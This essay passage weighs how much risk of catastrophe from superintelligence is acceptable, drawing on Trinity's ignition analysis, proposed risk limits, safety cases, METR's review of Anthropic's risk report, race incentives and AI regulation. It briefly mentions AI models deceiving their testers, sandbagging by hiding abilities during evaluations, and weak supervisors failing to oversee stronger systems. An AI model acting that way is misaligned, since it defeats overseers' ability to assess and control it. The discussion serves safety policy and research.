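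Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin set out the argument in a report. A fire could spread only if fusion heated the air faster than the air lost energy as radiation, so they compared the two rates. Where they lacked measurements, they assumed whatever made a fire most likely. The air still lost energy faster than it gained it at every temperature, though by a factor of only about 1.6 in the worst case. They added that only bombs far larger than any then under consideration could produce such temperatures, in a passage that Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes.

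Häggström treats their closing call for more work as a sign that the people in charge did not know the Trinity test was safe. But the report dates from August 1946, more than a year after the test. Bethe said the physicists had settled the question beforehand, and his only worry on the day was that the bomb might fizzle. If he remembered correctly more than 45 years later, Trinity was less reckless than Häggström suggests.

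Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, seems to have been less sure. In 1959 the writer Pearl Buck reported that he would have stopped the test if the chance of destroying the world had been more than about three in a million, and that calculations had put it slightly lower. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the physicist Adrian Kent (2003) points out that nobody could derive such a figure from the physicists' report. Bethe thought the figure far too high and suggested to Kent, through a colleague, that Compton had made it up. Some later accounts, including Horgan's, give the figure as one in three million, which is nine times smaller.

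Bethe had a physical argument that the fire could not spread, so he did not need a probability. Without such an argument about superintelligence, people have to decide what chance of catastrophe to accept.

### Proposed limits

In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, Scott Aaronson defines his "Faust parameter", named after the scholar who sold his soul for knowledge, as the chance of existential catastrophe he would accept in exchange for the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He writes that it might be as high as 2%. Some readers took this for his estimate of the danger. He then separately estimated a chance of about 2% that the AI race would play a central part in human extinction, and thought it at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity. He has since become more worried, and writes in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a later post about Yudkowsky and Soares's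 book, that governments need to be more cautious about AI.

The philosopher Huw Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, bases a much stricter limit on commercial aviation's accident rate. Airlines operate about 100,000 flights a day and have perhaps three serious accidents a year, or roughly one per ten million flights. Price suggests this rate as a "very crude upper bound" on the acceptable risk from an AI that could wipe out humanity.

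Kent's limit is stricter still. British rules on nuclear waste required operators to keep reducing the risk of an accident until it was below one in a million a year, and such an accident might typically kill about five people. A global catastrophe would have killed the six billion people alive when Kent wrote, about 1.2 billion times as many, so a consistent policy would allow a risk no higher than about 1 in 10<sup>15</sup> a year. Counting future generations would lower this to about 1 in 10<sup>22</sup>.

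The table shows how many deaths each limit would allow on average in a world of eight billion people.

| Who proposed the limit | Highest acceptable risk | Basis | Expected deaths at that risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aaronson | 2% | What he would risk for knowledge | 160 million |
| Compton, according to Buck | 3 in a million | The wartime need for an atomic bomb | 24,000 |
| Price | 1 in 10 million | Accidents in commercial aviation | 800 |
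| Kent | 1 in 10<sup>15</sup> a year | British rules on nuclear waste | 0.000008 a year |

Each limit implies a view about how much people stand to gain. On the scale from 0 for extinction to 100 for flourishing, someone who rates life now at 98 should accept a risk of up to 2%, assuming life would be safe without a launch. Price's limit implies a rating of 99.99999, which means that even a perfect superintelligence would improve life by only a hundred-thousandth of a point. A strict limit makes sense in aviation partly because a passenger gains fairly little from any one flight, whereas someone with a fatal disease might gain far more from AI.

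Price's limit is also too strict if waiting is dangerous. Suppose the background risk of extinction is 0.1% a year and a successful launch would remove it. Delaying the launch by a year to cut the AI risk from one in a million to one in ten million would expose humanity to about a thousand times as much risk as it removed. Price's limit is more useful as a level below which people can stop worrying than as a test every launch must pass. Kent partly accepts a similar criticism, since his calculation leaves out the possible benefits of taking the risk.

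A limit of zero would be useless, however. Häggström notes that crossing a street could set off a chain of events that ends in global catastrophe, much as a wrong turn in Sarajevo in 1914 helped start the First World War. Refusing to build superintelligence doesn't bring the risk to zero either. Kent cites an estimate that an asteroid ten kilometres wide, which could plausibly wipe out humanity, hits the Earth about once in 100 million years. Comparing a new risk with such natural dangers can show that it is small, but not that it is worth taking, because it adds to them. Some people nonetheless accept any new risk that is much smaller than the natural ones.

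A limit on acceptable risk is of little use unless someone can estimate the risk. The physicist Max Tegmark wants AI companies to calculate what he calls the Compton constant, the probability that people will lose control of an extremely capable AI. According to The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025), his own calculation gave a 90% probability that such an AI would pose an existential threat. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), he and three students studied whether weaker AI systems could supervise stronger ones. They modelled supervision as a contest and tried it in four games. When the strongest system was well ahead of its first supervisor, supervision succeeded about 52% of the time in a debating game and less than 14% of the time in the other three.

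These are real measurements, but they imply a 90% chance of losing control only if actual supervision would work like the games and nothing else would restrain the AI. Tegmark hopes that a figure agreed on by several companies would create the political will for global safety rules, but their agreement would not make the figure accurate if they all relied on the same doubtful assumptions.

### Unequal errors and the burden of proof

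Price focuses more on who has to prove what than on the exact limit. He starts from the philosopher Heather Douglas's observation that people adjust their standards of proof to how bad a mistake would be. An emergency room admits many patients who turn out to be healthy, because sending home someone who is having a heart attack would be worse. Criminal courts let some guilty people go free to avoid the worse mistake of convicting an innocent person. Wrongly dismissing a risk of extinction would be far worse than wrongly taking one seriously, so Price concludes that people who want to set the danger aside need much stronger evidence than people who want to investigate it.

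He was replying to a 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature* that dismissed talk of existential risk from AI as fearmongering. He argued that the editors could not have had strong enough evidence to dismiss the danger when leading AI researchers were worried, though he did not claim that it was real. Even an expert who is 99% sure that AI is harmless must allow for a 1% chance of being wrong. If one in a hundred such mistakes led to catastrophe, the risk would be one in 10,000, a thousand times Price's limit.

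This is a good argument for studying the danger but a weaker one for stopping AI development, because one side should bear a heavier burden of proof only to the extent that its errors would do more harm. Studying an imaginary danger wastes some researchers' time, whereas a long pause to avoid one could lead to many deaths if Bostrom is right about the benefits of superintelligence.

Another reason to make developers supply the evidence is that they can do so far more easily than outsiders, because they have the models, the training records and the money for tests. Häggström, who also puts the burden of proof on developers, thinks the current risk is well into double-digit percentages, though he accepts that others may dispute this.

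The loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which Price describes, shows what can happen when the burden of proof falls on the people giving the warning. The day before the launch in January 1986, engineers at the company that supplied the booster rockets said that cold weather could make the rubber seals fail. NASA officials objected angrily, the company's managers overruled the engineers, and all seven astronauts died. The engineers in effect had to prove that the launch was dangerous. NASA's managers said they had aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of disaster, while NASA's own engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. Two of the 135 shuttle missions ended in disaster, a rate much closer to the engineers' estimate.

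### Evidence short of proof

Critics of precaution object that nobody can prove a new technology safe, so a rule that demands proof would ban everything new. Taken literally, this is correct. Häggström himself points out that no finite set of tests can cover every situation an AI model will meet after release. Testing is also somewhat circular, because the results can be trusted only if the model cannot or will not deceive its testers, which is one of the things they are trying to find out.

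It is especially hard to show that a risk is very low. In *Probing the Improbable* (2010), Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg pointed out that an argument for a tiny risk may itself contain a mistake. Suppose a company calculates that its model has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a catastrophe, but there is a 1% chance that the calculation is flawed. If the risk would be 1% in that case, the overall risk is about one in 10,000, and nearly all of it comes from the possible flaw.

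Even excellent physicists make such mistakes. Before Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954, the bomb's designers expected an explosion equal to about 6 million tons of TNT. It was equal to 15 million, because they had overlooked how one form of lithium would react.

Kent found a different error in the safety studies for a particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory. Some people feared that the collider might create a strange form of matter that would consume the Earth. One group of physicists argued that the Moon had survived billions of years of similar collisions caused by cosmic rays, which put an upper bound on the risk. On some assumptions, this showed only that the risk was below about 1 in 10,000, yet the group wrote that it left "a comfortable margin of error". They removed the phrase after Kent objected.

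Another group's bound was 2 in 100 million over ten years, which allowed for up to 120 expected deaths. Kent doubted that any government would have authorised an experiment that was certain to kill 120 people. The true risk may well have been zero, and physicists had good theoretical reasons to think so, but the bound alone could not show that. Kent advises asking whether one would go ahead if the risk were as high as the bound. He also wants people to agree on a limit beforehand, start the research well before the experiment and include experts who have no stake in the result.

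Regulators approve aircraft and medicines without proof of perfect safety, and they could do the same for AI if they had a suitable standard of evidence. One candidate is the safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, warn that safety cases may no longer show that anyone understands the system, because developers are in a hurry and increasingly use AI to write them. They would require anyone who approves a system to show that they can explain the safety argument, reason with it, use it to make predictions, challenge it and revise it, and to list what they do not understand.

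Barrett and colleagues applied this method to an imaginary robotics company that wanted AI to write its code, and to Yudkowsky and Soares's argument that superintelligence would kill everyone. They have not yet tested it with a real decision-maker. They also found that AI developers do not provide the safety cases that their customers would need to build their own.

For an AI that might be able to take control of the world, a workable standard would require its developer to identify the plausible ways it could cause a catastrophe and show why each would fail, either because the model lacks a necessary ability or because something would reliably stop it. Independent reviewers would see all the evidence and estimate how likely the developer's argument was to be wrong. The developer could not launch the AI until the reviewers were satisfied.

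### METR's review of Anthropic

METR's October 2026 *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* gives some idea of how current evidence would fare under such a standard. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models had limited abilities, and less because of the company's safeguards and alignment training. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

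A model's limited ability is a good reason to think it is safe, and a developer can rely on that reason without knowing anything about the model's goals. But it no longer applies once models become capable enough. Anthropic would then need strong evidence about alignment or safeguards, which METR found to be the weakest part of Anthropic's case.

METR also knew of examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and these led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. People who read only the published report may therefore be too optimistic. Independent review is much more useful if the reviewers can see what a company would prefer not to publish.

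"Low" is also hard to compare with any of the proposed limits. A risk METR would call low might be above or below Aaronson's 2%. A best guess based on evidence this incomplete could not support a claim that the risk was below one in ten million.

### Whether anyone has agreed to the risk

Even a well-supported estimate of low risk leaves open whether a company may impose that risk on everyone else. Doctors need a patient's informed consent, and Häggström considers whether the same rule could apply to AI. He finds that it would prevent almost any project with wide effects, because each person could veto it. If one person in a billion objected to a launch, eight people would veto it. Most of the technological progress that has made people richer could not have happened under such a rule. But a weaker rule would leave people unable to opt out, and Sven Ove Hansson argues that such a rule should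 not be called informed consent.

Häggström concludes that AI companies need the collective consent of the population, given democratically. This would require elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters understood it, and he saw no such elections when he wrote in August 2025. He thinks companies would need this consent even if their plans succeeded, because success would still disrupt every part of the labour market and transform society. Going ahead without consent seems to him an injustice to everyone.

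This is a reasonable demand, since elected governments already decide which risks people must accept from traffic and power stations. But no election includes everyone a superintelligence could kill. American voters might approve a launch that endangered people in Nigeria, and children and future generations cannot vote. A majority with much to gain could also outvote people who were content with their lives.

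Lack of consent is a stronger objection to exposing people to a new danger than to withholding a possible benefit. In medicine, for example, a surgeon may not operate without a patient's consent, even if the operation would probably help. Sick people have not consented to a delay in advanced AI either, but that is a weaker objection to waiting than the public's lack of consent is to going ahead. Lack of consent is still hardly decisive if the danger is tiny and the benefit is huge.

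### Why one careful company is not enough

A company might accept a strict limit on risk, doubt that its model meets that limit, and still launch because it expects a rival to launch if it doesn't. In Tan's model of such a race, making the shared catastrophe larger does not deter the racers, and concern about safety can even make a company more eager to launch.

Suppose a company thinks it has a 75% chance of launching safely and its rival has a 65% chance. Success is worth 100 to whoever launches first, and a catastrophe is worth −150 to each of them. Launching is worth 0.75 × 100 − 0.25 × 150 = 37.5, and letting the rival go first is worth −0.35 × 150 = −52.5, a difference of 90. If a catastrophe were worth −1,500 instead, the difference would be 225. Tan calls this extra incentive the "saviour premium". Both companies may have it, because each may believe its own methods are safer, although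 at least one must be mistaken.

Tan suggests two ways to change these incentives. Regulators could require each company to put up a large deposit, which it would lose if it launched without an independent safety certificate. If both companies had a 70% chance of success, going first would be worth 70 more than going second, so a company that would lose a deposit of more than 70 by launching uncertified would do better to wait. Tan proposes a larger deposit, twice each player's loss from the catastrophe, so that a company would act as if it bore everyone's losses. He admits that nobody could post such a sum if the catastrophe were extinction. Companies might be able to afford the smaller deposit, but it would only make them wait and wouldn't ensure that the certificate was reliable.

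The second remedy is a binding agreement to share the prize. If the company that came second received half the gain, going first would bring no advantage. Either remedy would need an authority that both companies had to obey, which is hard to arrange if they are in different countries. Tan thinks reliable monitoring would help early in the race, because a company that knew its rival was far behind could slow down. Near the end, however, a company that learned through monitoring that it was about to lose could rush its launch.

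Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes only for himself, thinks a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would hold back AI development a good deal (*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, 2026). He puts particular weight on "building the brakes", or gaining the ability to slow down in case stronger evidence of danger appears. If humanity could survive only by slowing down, he writes, people who reject all restraint are in effect planning to die. His argument requires only that such a situation be realistic, not that it be likely.

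Carlsmith is more doubtful that restraint would work in practice. Governments have some control over computing power because the most advanced AI needs huge numbers of chips from a very specific supply chain. Research on better algorithms is much harder to monitor, and each improvement makes any hidden chips more useful. Suppose a secret project has 1% of the computing power it needs to build a dangerous model. If better algorithms halve that requirement every year, the project will have enough in less than seven years.

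An agreement only to stop would be simpler than one that also allowed safe progress, which would require an international body to evaluate new models before approving them. Carlsmith expects that these evaluations would be difficult to do without sharing valuable algorithms among countries that distrust one another. He also fears that restraint could backfire by concentrating power in a few hands or giving authoritarian governments an advantage. These problems don't make an unrestrained race any safer, but they are reasons to design an agreement carefully, because a bad one could be worse than none.

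### How precautionary the actual rules are

The European Union's AI Act is the most important precautionary law on advanced AI now in force. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if the developer used more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations to train it. The developer must then test the model, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents, even if nobody has shown that the model is dangerous. These duties have applied since August 2025. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines and call on a developer to restrict or withdraw a model.

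But the act does not require developers to obtain a licence before release, and it sets no maximum risk. A voluntary code of practice for complying with the act includes loss of human control among the dangers to assess. Companies that sign it promise not to proceed if the risk is unacceptable, but they write their own criteria for acceptable risk. Under Randall's template for precautionary rules, the act applies on little evidence of danger but requires a fairly mild response.

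Developers make stricter promises in their own safety frameworks. Häggström describes the first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from 2023, and notes that OpenAI's main competitors have similar ones. OpenAI rated each model low, medium, high or critical in four areas: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. The worst rating became the overall one. The company promised not to release a model still rated high after safeguards, and not to develop one further if it was still rated critical.

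These promises put the burden of proof on the developer, but the developer also judges whether it has met that burden and can rewrite the rules. OpenAI rewrote its rules in 2025. The new version treats sandbagging, in which a model hides its abilities during tests, as a research topic instead of something to test for. It also allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI attached conditions to this exception, but it is the kind that Tan's model would predict.

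In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a much stronger measure in September 2026, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill, which Congress has not passed, would outlaw superintelligence and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. The same month, Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, called for a ban in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), urging governments to act now instead of waiting for another warning shot.

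The bill is strongly precautionary because it would ban a system for its abilities alone, whatever its developer could show about its safety. Reason magazine objected in the title of a November article that the ban would criminalise today's AI. That depends on how broadly the bill defines the precursor traits. Setting any threshold further below superintelligence widens the margin of safety but rules out a larger number of useful systems.

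The rules in force therefore make developers assess catastrophic risk without requiring them to keep it below any agreed level. The proposed ban would apply even to developers who could keep it below such a level. In November Casar gave priority to a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI), the process most likely to bring superintelligence suddenly. Lawmakers would still have to decide how much of the research AI may do, since AI companies already use their models to help develop the next ones.
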